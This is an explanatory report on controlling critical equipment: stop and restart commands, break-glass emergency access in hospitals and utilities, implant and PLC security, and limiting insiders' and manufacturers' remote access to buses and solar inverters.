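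Designers can choose what "stop" makes an aircraft do. A drone that cuts its motors in mid-air will fall on whatever is below. If the same command makes it hover and then land, a false stop does less harm, so the drone can accept the command with a weaker check. ISO allows something similar for machines on the ground, where an emergency stop may slow the machine at a chosen rate or follow a set shutdown sequence.

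At a pumping station, the harm from a false stop depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the tank is full at 4 metres and the town draws it down by half a metre an hour. The pump normally stays off until the level reaches 2 metres, so a false stop changes nothing for the first four hours. After eight hours the tank is empty and the town loses pressure, which creates the same risk of contamination that followed the attacks of July 2026.

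The station could obey the command first and use those four hours to check it. It would accept a remote stop from an unverified sender, sound an alarm, and start the pump again at 2 metres unless an authorised operator had confirmed the stop. An attacker might send the command again, so the station should accept only one unverified stop until someone has investigated. A worker with a hand in the pump needs firmer protection, such as a local emergency stop or the padlock on the power switch.

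### One command for a whole fleet

A false stop command does more harm when it can reach many machines, and that reach also makes it more attractive to attackers. If the factory button in the example stopped several identical machines at once, at a cost of $20,000 each, and the other figures stayed the same, a check would become worthwhile at about 1,100 machines. If the wider reach also raised the number of attacks from one a century to one a year, a check would be worthwhile at 12 machines.

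In March 2022, a supplier loaded a software update with a date-coding error into the computers that control signalling equipment on Polish railways. Traffic halted on about 80% of PKP PLK's lines. *Funkcjonowanie systemów zarządzania kryzysowego na kolei* (2024), a report by the national audit office, NIK, counts 457 cancelled trains and 128,579 minutes of delay, or about 89 days. This was an authorised update rather than an attack or a stop command, but a false stop command with the same reach could cause similar disruption.

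Owners can require less proof for a command that stops one machine than for one that stops a whole fleet. Anyone beside a driverless car might be able to stop that car, while a command to halt every car in a city would need a signature and perhaps a second approver. The same reasoning applies to a command that halts many AI training jobs at once. But a fleet may have to stop quickly, for instance when an update has disabled the brakes on every car. One person on duty could then be allowed to stop a few dozen cars immediately, starting with those in the most danger, while a colleague reviews the command for the rest.

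The system that carries the commands can also become a common point of failure. On the evening of 23 June 2026, Germany's railway held all its trains at stations for about two hours after its digital radio system failed, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Tajemnicza awaria w Niemczech. Przestały jeździć pociągi* (2026). Holding the trains was presumably the safe choice, but one fault had the effect of a national stop command. If vehicles relied on a central server to check stop commands, a server failure could leave them unable to verify a genuine one. Each vehicle should therefore store the keys it needs to check commands by itself.

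### Restarting needs more authority than stopping

ISO treats restarting differently from stopping. After an emergency stop, no start command can work until someone deliberately resets the stop by releasing the device that triggered it. The reset must not start the machine, only allow a separate start command, which gives people time to check that nobody is still inside.

The rule supports this difference. A false restart can injure someone, while a refused restart usually costs only production. In the illustrative button case, exchanging the two costs gives

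0.01 × 0.9 × $5 million = $45,000 against 2 × 0.02 × $20,000 = $800,

so a check on restarting is clearly worthwhile, although a check on stopping the same machine was not.

On Polish railways, too, a train brakes at once for an unverified signal but leaves only after staff have established that the line is safe. Checking after the stop removes the risk of refusing a genuine one and keeps most false stops short.

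Accepting stop commands without proof of the sender works less well against someone who keeps transmitting. If staff need five minutes to clear each alarm, an attacker who repeats the signal every five minutes can keep a line closed all day. After clearing dozens of false alarms, a controller may also check the next one carelessly, and a train could then set off towards a real obstruction. A railway that accepts unverified stop commands therefore has to find and remove persistent senders, which took more than a year in Wrocław.

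At the pumping station, strict control over restarting has the same drawback as the padlock. If the only person who can restart the pump is unreachable, the town may run short of water. The utility needs someone on every shift who has the authority to restart the pump and is close enough to inspect it before the tank runs out.

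## How do people get in when the normal credentials fail?

A controller's checks will sometimes lock out the right person. An engineer's phone may be flat when the login needs a code from it, the only supervisor who can approve a change may be in hospital, or an attacker may have changed the password. Owners therefore need emergency access, which bypasses the normal check and leaves a record. Computer scientists usually call it "break-glass" access, after fire alarms that people set off by breaking a glass cover.

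Under the supervisor override in IEC 62443, a supervisor first agrees to raise someone's privileges. With emergency access, the person who needs access takes it without prior approval, and someone else judges later whether that was right.

### Acting first and explaining later

Povey (1999) argues in *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* that security systems account for the risk of granting access but rarely for the risk of refusing it. In the paper's example, a user comes to work early with an urgent deadline and finds that somebody has changed the printer's configuration. The administrator can't be found. Users normally shouldn't edit the configuration file, but refusing this user access means a missed deadline.

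Povey sorted actions into legitimate ones, which the rules explicitly allow, dangerous ones, which they explicitly forbid, and "questionable" ones, which may be proper but need privileges the user does not normally have. Most systems refuse questionable actions, but Povey's "optimistic" access control allows them, logs them and lets an administrator reverse them afterwards.

The scheme depends on that reversal. Clark and Wilson, whose rules for separating duties appeared earlier, wanted users to change data only through procedures that keep it valid. Povey relaxed this rule to let a procedure leave the data wrong, provided a second procedure can correct it. The system must run only procedures that have such a corrective procedure, and it must record everything needed for the reversal in a log that users can add to but not alter. It must also still establish who the user is, so optimistic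 access control loosens authorisation but not authentication, and doesn't help an engineer who has lost a password.

Povey assumed that most users behave well, that they seldom need to take questionable actions, and that administrators can repair any damage. Accounting systems looked like a poor fit because of the risk of fraud, but health care looked more suitable because people there work together under time pressure.

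The assumption that damage can be repaired is the weakest of these outside a computer's file system. Restoring a setpoint does not undo an overflow, and a nurse who has read a neighbour's medical record will still know what it says. A water utility could still use the idea for actions that stay harmless for a while, which excludes firmware updates. If a tank is at 2 metres, fills at 1 metre an hour and normally stops at 4 metres, a colleague has two hours to object after an operator forces the pump on without permission.

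### How far the glass opens

Organisations have traditionally provided emergency access through special accounts. Brucker and Petritsch (2009), in *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, describe four steps:

1. Create the accounts in advance, while there is time to think about what they should allow.
2. Distribute the details so that people can reach them quickly, for example on a smart card or on a printed page in a glass cabinet.
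3. Monitor the accounts and alert an administrator when somebody uses one.
4. Clean up afterwards.

For a utility, cleaning up would include changing the password on the printed page, because whoever used it now knows it.

Such accounts often carry very broad powers, so an operator who needs one extra permission gets all of them. Brucker and Petritsch, then at the software company SAP, proposed emergency levels instead. Each level is a set of rules that allows everything the ordinary rules allow and something more. In their notation, a policy *p* refines a policy *p*′ if

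everything that *p* allows ⊆ everything that *p*′ allows,

so the ordinary policy refines every emergency level. The table shows how a pumping station might use two levels.

| Level | What an operator may do | What the system does each time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Change setpoints within narrow limits, switch to manual, stop the station | Logs the command |
| Low emergency | Also force an output | Logs it and messages the supervisor |
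| High emergency | Also reload the last approved program | Logs it, calls a manager and opens a review for the next morning |

Suppose both emergency levels are active and an operator tries to force the pump on. The system checks the ordinary rules, which don't allow the command, and then the low level, which does. It stops there, so the supervisor gets a message but nobody wakes the manager. The system refuses any command that no active level allows, so the operator cannot update the firmware even in an emergency. The system may also ask the operator to confirm that they mean to override the normal rules.

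A separate policy determines who can switch the levels on and off. An operator alone at night should be able to switch on at least the low level, or emergency access will again depend on somebody answering a phone. That level should also switch off automatically. An hour might be enough for a pump, after which the operator would have to request access again.

### Exceptions that hospitals use every day

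Hospitals depend heavily on exceptions to normal access controls because, as Røstad argues in *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), care is too unpredictable for strict rules, and in a crisis having the information matters more than privacy. When it is unclear whether someone should have access, hospital record systems allow it, unlike most safety-critical systems.

*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital that relied on exceptions to its normal access controls. Staff used the exceptions so often, and in so many parts of the hospital, that the researchers no longer considered them exceptions. The logs were too large to search for misuse, and many of the recorded reasons came from a ready-made list or explained nothing.

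In the Norwegian master's thesis *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, Hystad (2014) reports figures from Røstad's later study of eight hospitals. Their system had one exception for emergencies and another for legitimate needs that the ordinary rules did not foresee, such as when a patient moves between departments as the diagnosis changes. In one month, staff used the emergency exception 67 times. They used the general exception 54,096 times, in about 17% of all cases in which they looked at a record.

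At that volume, reviewing cases afterwards can hardly replace requiring permission beforehand. If each review takes five minutes, 54,096 cases take about 4,500 hours, a month's work for 28 full-time staff, while the 67 emergencies take less than six hours. Separating the two routes at least kept the emergency log short enough to read in full.

People also stop thinking about a warning they see every day. At Rikshospitalet, a large hospital in Oslo, the general exception accounted for about 15% of opened documents, and a third of its heaviest users did not deliberately choose the reason they gave. Researchers interviewed 17 heavy users, and about half called the step irritating, while the rest said one gets used to it.

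Software can narrow the search. In a trial at Oslo University Hospital that ended in 2012, a program compared about 7.3 million record lookups with patterns that might indicate snooping. It gave 150 of them an especially high score, and clinic managers followed up 29. Such a program will miss a snooper whose lookups resemble ordinary work, but 150 cases are few enough for people to examine.

Logging can deter people from using access they need, and no system records these false refusals. In one Norwegian survey that Hystad cites, 5.1% of respondents had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the system would trace it to them. An operator who expects to be interrogated after every use of emergency access may similarly hesitate while a tank overflows. Reviewers should make clear that honest mistakes in an emergency will not be punished.

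### A button with nothing behind it

Patients in Australia can restrict who sees their My Health Record, the national health record. A clinic or pharmacy can override the restriction if there is a serious threat to the public, or if there is a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety and it cannot reasonably get the patient's consent. The override opens restricted documents but not ones the patient has deleted or hidden. It lasts at most five days, according to the Australian Digital Health Agency, which runs the system and receives an automatic notice of each use. *My Health Record emergency access function*, guidance from the country's privacy regulator, the OAIC, says the override should rarely be needed and that misuse can lead to civil and criminal penalties.

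The Australian National Audit Office found that monthly use of the override rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, around 0.1% of all access to the system. Only 8.2% of these uses involved a record with restrictions, so in the rest there was nothing to override. The auditors recommended more training. The software could also hide the override button when a record has no restrictions, which would leave reviewers with perhaps 17 cases a month instead of 205.

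The agency asked for a written explanation of every use. Some organisations never replied, and some replies suggested a breach of the law, but by the time of the audit the agency had not referred any of these cases to the privacy regulator. Reviewing each use afterwards is a weak substitute for requiring permission first if the review has no consequences.

The regulator later surveyed 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies that had used emergency access in 2022, according to the agency's logs. In OAIC's *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system*, 65% of respondents said they had not used it. Only 28% recorded each use, and fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. Of the 89 with a written policy on keeping these records, almost half did not keep them. Some respondents used emergency access when the patient had consented, or to open their own record.

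The Norwegian hospitals' ordinary access rules were too narrow for the work. Staff at the Australian clinics mostly used emergency access when they did not need it, often without realizing they had used it. A utility can look for both problems by counting how often operators use emergency access and for which commands. If they use it to force an output every week, that permission probably belongs in the ordinary matrix. If they use it for commands they could already give, the screen or the training is at fault.

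### A stranger's defibrillator

An implanted defibrillator is a controller that monitors the heart and delivers a shock when the rhythm becomes dangerous. Doctors read and adjust it by radio with an external device called a programmer. If the patient collapses far from home, a doctor who has never met them may need to change its settings immediately, and the patient may be unable to give a password or consent.

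*Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators* (Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin and colleagues, 2008) reports tests of one implant model, sold in the United States from 2003. No technical measure restricted the use of its programmers to authorised staff. That helps an emergency room doctor, but the implant also obeyed a radio that was not a programmer.

Researchers replayed recorded commands to an implant from up to several centimetres away, making it disclose the patient's name and diagnosis, switch off its treatments and deliver a shock normally reserved for testing. They did this on a laboratory bench, with no patient involved, and did not try greater distances. They knew of no patient whom an attacker had harmed in this way.

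The part of the programmer that a doctor holds against the patient's chest contains a magnet, which closes a switch inside the implant and makes it start sending data. The implant accepted every type of replayed command that the researchers tried, whether or not a magnet was near. Requiring the magnet for commands could have provided simple proof that somebody was at the bedside, much like the key switch on a PLC.

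The software on the implant's programmer made it hard for a doctor to order the test shock by accident while the treatments that would correct its effects were off. The implant did not enforce the same rule, so anyone who bypassed the programmer also bypassed the safeguard. Halperin and colleagues concluded that the implant should itself check that these treatments are on before running such a test. Similarly, if a pump's setpoint limit exists only on the control room's screen, it does not stop a command from another computer.

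Requiring a secret key to change a medical implant's settings would keep out strangers, but also any emergency doctor who doesn't have the key. Suppose 100,000 people have such an implant, 1 in 100 of them needs urgent adjustment at an unfamiliar hospital each year, and the key is unavailable in 5% of those cases. This requirement would then delay treatment for 50 people a year. That is a serious drawback when no attacks are known, but if the maker waits for the first attack before adding a key, thousands of patients will already have implants without one.

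Checking a request also uses power. An attacker might drain an implant's battery just by sending repeated requests that the implant has to reject, and replacing the battery requires surgery.

Halperin and colleagues therefore built prototypes of three defences that draw their power from the incoming radio signal:

- An alarm sounds whenever someone communicates with the implant by radio.
- A cryptographic check verifies the programmer's key.
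- The implant transmits a new key as sound and vibration, which the patient can hear and feel.

They tested the alarm under a centimetre of bacon, with minced beef beneath it, to imitate a human chest. It reached 84 decibels at the surface, and they could easily hear it from a metre away. None of the prototypes went into a real implant.

The alarm never blocks access, so it cannot delay a doctor. It is close to Povey's approach, except that the patient reviews the access, which an unconscious patient cannot do. Anyone close enough to receive the transmitted key gets access, including almost any doctor treating the patient. Other researchers had proposed deriving the key from measurements of the patient's body, which would have a similar effect if only someone touching the patient could take them.

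Accepting touch as a credential is defensible because someone who can touch a patient can already hurt them in many ways. Giving that person access to the implant adds less danger than giving it to a stranger across the street. It still adds some, because a hostile relative could switch off the treatments without leaving a visible injury. If a faint signal or a moving ambulance spoils the measurement, the implant will lock out a doctor who should have access, so designers need to test the measurement on sick people as well as healthy ones.

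Longer-range radio is convenient, which makes a rule based on touch harder to maintain. By 2008, newer defibrillators could communicate over greater distances, for example with a home monitor while the patient slept. A manufacturer could keep this convenience by allowing data to be read from a distance but requiring close range to change any settings.

### Getting back into a locked PLC

A utility locked out of a PLC can also get back in through physical access. Rockwell Automation (2026) published recovery instructions on 30 July, when attackers were setting passwords on water utilities' controllers. The notice first covered the MicroLogix 1400 and then added the 1100. Since September it has also covered the Micro850 and Micro820. On all four, someone on site can remove an unknown password, but doing so also erases the program.

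| Controller | What somebody does on site | How the password goes | What else goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroLogix 1400 | Cuts the power and disconnects the battery | The memory loses its contents | Program, data and network settings |
| MicroLogix 1100 | Selects program mode on the built-in screen and attaches a serial cable | A firmware update clears it | Program |
| Micro850 | Moves a switch to program mode and connects by USB | A firmware reset clears it | Program, data and network settings |
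| Micro820 | Selects program mode with an add-on display or a memory card | A firmware reset clears it | Everything in the controller's memory |

The 1400 can be erased without a computer, which makes it the simplest to recover and the easiest to sabotage. Erasing the other three takes the right software and, except perhaps for the Micro820, a cable. On the Micro850 and Micro820, staff must choose the reset option, because an ordinary firmware upgrade or downgrade keeps the password.

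Because the reset erases the program along with the password, someone who opens the cabinet without knowing the password can't copy the program or quietly change part of it. If the reset removed only the password, the utility would have its pump back sooner, but anyone with a few minutes alone at the station could read or alter the program. Erasure also removes any changes the attackers made to the program before they locked it.

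The same design lets anyone inside the fence stop the station. Intruders could also load their own program after the reset, because the empty controller has no password yet. If they already had a copy of the utility's project file, their program might look normal from the control room. If the old password stops working or the controller stops asking for one, it may have been reset, and staff should compare its program with a clean copy before trusting it.

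The arrangement works well against the July attackers, because they were nowhere near the stations, but badly against a dismissed technician who still has the gate key. A cabinet lock and a door alarm therefore protect the PLC's program as well as its hardware.

### The backup is part of the key

Rockwell Automation warns that after a reset, the MicroLogix 1400's program "cannot be recovered from the controller", so the utility must have an offline copy before resetting it. It also needs the programming software, a suitable cable and the controller's network settings. Without the copy, someone has to write the program again, and until that is done, it may be better to leave a locked controller alone if it is still running the pump correctly.

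Missing backups are easy to overlook when there are many stations. If each backup has a 90% chance of being complete and readable, a utility with six locked controllers has only a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that all six backups work. At 99% per backup, the chance that all six work rises to 94%.

A copy can also be clean but out of date. Suppose operators lowered the tank's stop level from 4 metres to 3.5 last spring because of a crack near the top. Restoring a backup from the previous winter would reset the level to 4 metres, and the tank would leak again. The utility should save a new copy after every lasting change to the program or settings, keep older copies in case the newest contains an attacker's changes, and practise restoring one on a spare controller.

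Rockwell Automation also advises owners to keep passwords in a managed vault, software that stores them securely, so that staff do not lose access. But the same network failure that makes staff urgently need a password may also make the vault unreachable. Staff could then use a printed copy kept in a sealed envelope in a locked cabinet at the station. If the seal is broken, the utility needs to find out why and set a new password.

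### Running the pump by hand

Manual operation needs no password, key file or network, and it can keep water flowing while an engineer looks for a backup. But it works only if the manual switch is independent of the PLC. At some stations the switch connects directly to the pump's motor starter. At others, "manual" is a button on a screen or a switch that the PLC reads, so manual control may also fail if the PLC is locked or erased. A utility can check by turning the PLC off during a quiet hour, with an engineer present, and trying to start the pump manually.

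The operator also takes over the PLC's other jobs. At the pumping station, the low-water alarm normally keeps working in manual mode, but if it runs through the PLC, it may fail with it. Someone then has to check the chamber's water level by eye, know how low it can safely fall, and get readings from the tank on the hill without the usual display.

The work is simple but constant. Suppose the tank rises by 1 metre an hour with the pump on and falls by half a metre an hour with it off. The tank takes six hours to go from 2 metres to 4 and back, so an operator has to start the pump four times a day and stop it four times. One person looking after five such stations would have 40 of these tasks a day, or one every 36 minutes, including driving time.

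Covering one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A utility with 40 stations would need eight posts and about 34 people, not counting cover for holidays and illness. Letting the tanks fall to 1 metre before refilling would cut the visits by a third, but would halve the minimum amount of water available for fighting a fire.

Few utilities could run every station by hand for long, so they should decide in advance which stations to run that way and which the town can do without for a few days. The FBI advises owners to test their manual controls, their standby systems and their ability to run parts of the system in isolation. A drill should include a night shift and people who joined after the station became automatic, because those newer staff may never have started a pump without a screen.

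## What if the person or company with access is the threat?

A valid password or signature shows that a command came from someone the owner once trusted. That person may since have left the job or turned hostile. A manufacturer that keeps access to equipment after selling it may also have different interests from the buyer. The controller's checks accept commands from both, so the owner has to withdraw or limit their authority.

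### Sewage pumps at Maroochy Shire

Maroochy Shire, a district about 100 km north of Brisbane in Australia, had 142 sewage pumping stations that took commands by radio. *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, by Abrams and Weiss, describes how Vitek Boden used the radio link to attack the sewage system in 2000. Boden had supervised the system's installation for about two years as an employee of the contractor, Hunter Watertech. He resigned in December 1999 and asked the council for a job, but it turned him down in January.

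Between 28 February and 23 April he drove around the district on at least 46 occasions, sending commands with a two-way radio, a laptop and one of the small computers that ran the stations. Pumps failed to run, alarms did not reach the central computer, and 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) puts the cost at A$176,000 for the council and more than A$500,000 for the contractor. The number of faults did not return to normal until October, more than five months after police caught him.

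A jury found Boden guilty on 30 counts, 27 of them for computer intrusions, and he received two years in prison. On appeal, the court set aside six convictions but did not change his sentence, according to Queensland Judgments. The figure of 46 occasions is therefore higher than the number of intrusion convictions the courts upheld.

At first the faults looked like installation errors in a new system, and no log pointed to another cause. Hunter Watertech reinstalled the software, but the faults continued, so it began recording the radio traffic. Its investigator found false messages carrying the number of station 14. He renumbered the real station 14 as station 3, so that any further message from "14" had to be false. He then set his program to ignore those messages, but the intruder switched to number 1.

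Boden had no account for the council to close. The system accepted messages from any device with the right frequency, a plausible station number and Hunter Watertech's configuration software. Hunter Watertech should have collected its equipment when he left, and its contract with the council should have required this. Abrams and Weiss found no sign of such a requirement in the contract, and neither organisation had a security policy.

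Even that might not have stopped someone with his knowledge, who could have bought a similar radio and kept a copy of the software. To shut him out reliably, the system would have needed a secret key for each device and a way to cancel one key without disturbing the others. If all 142 stations had shared one key, the council would have had to replace it at every station whenever somebody left the contractor's team. At an hour per station, that would have taken 142 hours each time.

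Roughly two months passed between Boden's resignation and the first faults, so a monthly check of who still held equipment would probably have been soon enough to revoke his access.

When someone with an account leaves, the employer should change any shared passwords the leaver knew and check which other accounts the leaver could control, as well as closing that account. Crimeline's case note *Steffan Needham* (2019) describes a man who logged in to his former employer's system, changed another user's password and terminated 23 servers. One customer estimated its losses at £500,000, and nine people there lost their jobs.

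### What two bus makers could reach

A manufacturer's access is harder to withdraw, because the owner may need it for repairs and may not know how far it extends. In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, cut off from outside signals, to investigate how far the manufacturer's access went.

The new Chinese bus, made by Yutong, could receive software updates wirelessly, according to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*. Yutong had direct access to each of its buses for updates and diagnostics, and a mobile connection through a Romanian SIM card reached the control system for the battery and power supply. The cameras were not connected to the internet. The three-year-old Dutch bus, made by VDL, could not receive wireless updates.

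Ruter inferred from this access that Yutong could "in theory" stop a bus or make it unusable, but it did not report that anyone had stopped one. Some news coverage blurred this difference, including Fortune (2025), which wrote that the test showed the manufacturer could turn the buses off remotely. The two buses differed in age as well as country of origin, so the test cannot show that Dutch makers in general have less access than Chinese ones.

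Ruter found little evidence of a secret way to shut down the Yutong bus. According to electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025), Ruter described the bus's systems as "barely integrated" and therefore less well concealed than a hidden backdoor. The bus had only one connection between its critical functions and the outside world, which made it easy to isolate.

Yutong denied that it could control the buses. It said in Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* that updates need the operator's explicit approval and affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. That is hard to reconcile with a connection that reaches the battery and power controls. Both accounts could be true if Yutong was describing how it uses the connection and Ruter was describing what the connection allows. In that case, the operator depends on Yutong to follow its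 own rules and keep intruders out of its systems. Experts had also found vulnerabilities in an update platform that Yutong used, but the provider has since fixed them.

Britain's investigation similarly concluded in January 2026 that the buses could technically be disabled remotely (RSIS, 2026). In May, the transport secretary told a parliamentary committee that England's roughly 600 Yutong buses receive updates only in a workshop or garage (summarised in Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses*, 2026). This stops the maker from changing the software remotely only if the buses reject updates that arrive any other way.

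Norway's transport ministry proposed a different response in August, in *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026). The ministry acknowledges that all modern buses may have this weakness, whoever makes them and whether or not they are electric, and considers it unlikely that Chinese actors would attack their own brands. Its main concern is that, without new measures, by 2033 about 60% of Norway's buses could come from countries with which Norway has no security cooperation, and that an attack on one supplier might disable much of the fleet. It therefore wants to advise counties to buy a substantial share of their buses from partner countries and to use several makers.

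Using several makers makes misuse more likely but limits how many buses a city loses to any one incident. Suppose each maker's access has a 1% chance of being misused in a given year. A city with one maker has a 1% chance of losing every bus, while a city that splits its buses evenly among four has a nearly 4% chance of losing at least a quarter of them. The second city is still better off if it can cope with losing a quarter of its buses but not all of them.

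### The inverters that stopped working

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes and power grids use. In November 2024, some inverters in the United States made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working and displayed an error message.

Accounts differ on the cause and extent of the Deye inverter shutdown. Utility Dive, citing Reuters, reports that the inverters "were disabled from China". Deye told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that it had not controlled them remotely and that only a few had displayed a message. It said the inverters regularly check whether they are authorised and automatically display the warning if the check fails. It also said its contracts barred distributors from selling uncertified models in the United States. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* describes a wider shutdown and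 says that only inverters without an internet connection kept working.

Whether an employee sent a command or the software applied a rule Deye had written earlier, the manufacturer had decided when equipment in the owners' homes could run. Sol-Ark, an American company whose own inverters contain Deye hardware and software, said it had no control over Deye's actions. It offered affected households replacement inverters at a reduced price.

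In the same month, Lithuania passed a law blocking remote access from China to solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts. The threshold exempts most homes, but a company that could switch off 20,000 household inverters of 5 kilowatts each would control as much capacity as a 100-megawatt power plant.

A legal ban also needs technical enforcement. Utilities typically use firewalls to stop inverters from communicating directly with China, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. But two unnamed people told Reuters that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. Such a device can bypass the firewall if it has its own mobile connection.

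The United States went further on 28 July 2026, when its communications regulator added foreign-produced inverters and mobile robots to a list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk (FCC, 2026). New models can no longer get the authorisation they need for sale. Officials had concluded that connected inverters could be disabled remotely, according to *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (Morgan Lewis, 2026).

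This rule depends on where an inverter is produced, not on who can send it commands. The manufacturer of an American-made inverter could have the same power to shut it down. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke suggests that manufacturers consider inverters that have no built-in wireless and are controlled through external equipment. That design could help owners wherever the inverter is made, because they could disconnect or replace the external equipment themselves. The firm also warns solar developers that the ban may restrict inverter supply.

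### Why owners may still want the maker to have access

Manufacturers sometimes need to reach equipment quickly, because they may discover a dangerous fault long after selling a product, which they usually understand better than its owner does. The American ban allows for this. Owners can keep the devices they have, and Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* mentions software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers.

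Suppose 300 buses have a battery fault that causes one fire in every 10,000 days of service, and the maker has written software that prevents these fires. The table compares three ways to install the fix.

| Method | Days of service before the fix, all buses together | Expected fires |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless update at the end of the first day | 300 | 0.03 |
| Wireless update after two more days of inspection | 900 | 0.09 |
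| Workshop update, 20 buses a day | 2,400 | 0.24 |

The operator could avoid the risk by parking all the buses, but passengers would lose their service. If the buses keep running, inspecting a wireless update for two days is much safer than waiting until they are in the workshop. Ruter is introducing a similar arrangement that delays signals to the buses so it can inspect updates before they arrive.

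Inspection works better against careless makers than against hostile ones. An operator can test an update on one bus and see whether the brakes still work, but it may miss a hidden function that stays inactive for a year. Samferdselsdepartementet warns that vulnerabilities in vehicle software are hard to find.

### Which parties can act without anyone else?

Before limiting anyone's access, an owner needs to know who can really make a change. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?*, published in August 2026 by Wu, Wang and Zhang of the Chinese security company Havenlon, sets out a method for finding this out. A permission matrix records who is allowed to act, whereas this method looks for everyone who could cause the action, with or without permission. In simplified form, it has four steps:

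1. Choose one action, such as loading a particular program onto a PLC.
2. List every route by which it could happen, including updates, password recovery, overrides and maintenance access.
3. For each route, list the parties whose participation it requires. Count people or devices under common control as one party.
4. Cross out any group that contains a smaller group able to do the same thing.

If Req(*w*) is the group of parties that route *w* requires, the result is

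smallest groups = min {Req(*w*) for every possible route *w*},

where "min" means removing every group that contains another group on the list.

Wu and colleagues give the example of a device that signs data using a protected key. Normally one party requests a signature and a second party, which controls the device's check, has to accept the request. A third party maintains the device and can install firmware that signs without the check, without needing anyone's approval. The smallest groups that can get data signed are therefore the first two parties together and the third party alone.

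Recovering lost credentials can have the same effect. If one administrator can reset the credentials of all three approvers, requiring approval from any two of them gives no protection against that administrator. A formal review can also fail if someone bypasses it, as happened in 2025 when somebody changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok without authorisation. In their model of Havenlon's protocol, Wu and colleagues found that the normal route needs five parties, but replacing a certificate opens a route that needs only three.

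### Applying the method to the pumping station

Under the pumping station's permission matrix, the supervisor approves a new program and the engineer loads it. Suppose the software blocks unapproved programs but doesn't stop the engineer from resetting a password without the required approval. Suppose also that the manufacturer can install firmware remotely.

| Route to a new program | Who has to take part |
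|---|---|
| The supervisor approves it and the engineer loads it | Supervisor and engineer |
| The engineer resets the supervisor's password, then approves the program as the supervisor | Engineer |
| The manufacturer installs firmware that contains a different program | Manufacturer |
| Someone opens the cabinet, erases the PLC and loads a program | Anyone with the cabinet key and the right software |

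Under the matrix, engineers cannot reset their own passwords, but here the engineer resets someone else's. Because the engineer can act alone, the method removes the combination of supervisor and engineer. Three parties remain, and each can replace the program without the others.

With the illustrative 10% chance that an attacker controls each party, the chance that the attacker controls at least one of the three is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The utility might mistakenly think that its approval rule limits false acceptances to 1%.

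The utility can close two of these routes. The software could require a manager outside the shift to approve any reset of the supervisor's password, so the engineer would need help from the supervisor or the manager. The PLC could reject new firmware, even from the manufacturer, until the utility approves it.

Access through the cabinet is worth keeping for recovery after a lockout, with a door alarm to reveal misuse. Wu and colleagues also accept that letting one party act alone may be reasonable when availability matters.

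They also suggest testing whether the people a check is supposed to restrain can

- change its rules,
- supply everything it asks for,
- switch it off, or
- go around it.

The engineer who resets the supervisor's password can supply everything the approval check asks for. Someone who erases the PLC goes around the check.

If an engineer who can change the controller's instructions or mode can also delete every log entry that shows a problem and decide which version is official, nobody may find out what happened. Keeping the log under someone else's control makes a change harder to hide, though it does not prevent it.

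The method's answer will be wrong if the list of routes is incomplete, for example because the utility has forgotten a contractor's modem. Counting parties also does not show how likely they are to conspire, or whether one could deceive another. A manufacturer might persuade the utility to approve harmful firmware by calling it an urgent fix. Wu and colleagues tested the method on models of systems rather than on working installations, so it is unclear how many routes a small utility would find with it.

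### Four remedies and who pays for them

| Remedy | What it prevents or reveals | Main weakness | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt revocation | Access by people who have left | Does not restrain anyone who still has a valid role | The owner and its contractors |
| Local consent to remote sessions | Remote changes that the owner has not agreed to | Someone must be available and able to judge the request | The owner |
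| Update keys split between maker and owner | Updates that only one side has signed | A lost key can block urgent fixes | Both |
| A public log of signed updates | Secret updates aimed at one customer | Someone has to examine the log | The maker, and whoever examines it |

Prompt revocation is the best remedy for a case like Boden's, but it depends on the contractor reporting that somebody has left. Access that expires automatically doesn't need a report. If credentials last 30 days, someone who leaves keeps access for 15 days on average. A contractor with 20 engineers would then need about 240 renewals a year. If 1% of renewals fail, one of the engineers will be locked out two or three times a year, perhaps during an emergency. The contractor would do most of the extra work and probably include it in its prices.

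When remote access requires local consent, the maker's connection stays off until someone at the utility turns it on for a particular job, and it turns off afterwards. This suits planned maintenance, but an owner who needs help at night must have somebody on duty to approve it. Households can't be expected to judge an inverter's firmware, so their installer or grid company might have to do it for them. Staff may also come to approve every request out of habit.

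With split keys, the device installs an update only if both the maker and the owner have signed it. The maker has to redesign its update system, and the owner has to protect a key and keep it available. If the maker goes bankrupt, the owner could be left without updates, so an independent organisation might hold a third key, with any two of the three enough to approve an update. The arrangement also has to cover how lost keys are replaced, because a maker that can replace the owner's key by itself could do so when the key isn't lost and then sign for both sides.

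A public log lists every update the maker has signed, in a form that lets outsiders detect later changes to the list. Devices refuse any update that is not on it. A maker that wanted to disable the buses in one city would first have to publish the update, where researchers and other customers could examine it. The log is most useful if devices wait a day or two before installing an update, although this would delay urgent fixes. The log covers only updates, so if a bus already accepts a remote stop command, the maker can send one without publishing anything.

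A public log therefore needs to be combined with local consent or a firewall that blocks live commands. Large operators such as Ruter can build their own firewalls, but a town with three pumping stations probably cannot, and would have to rely on its contractor or share the cost with other towns.

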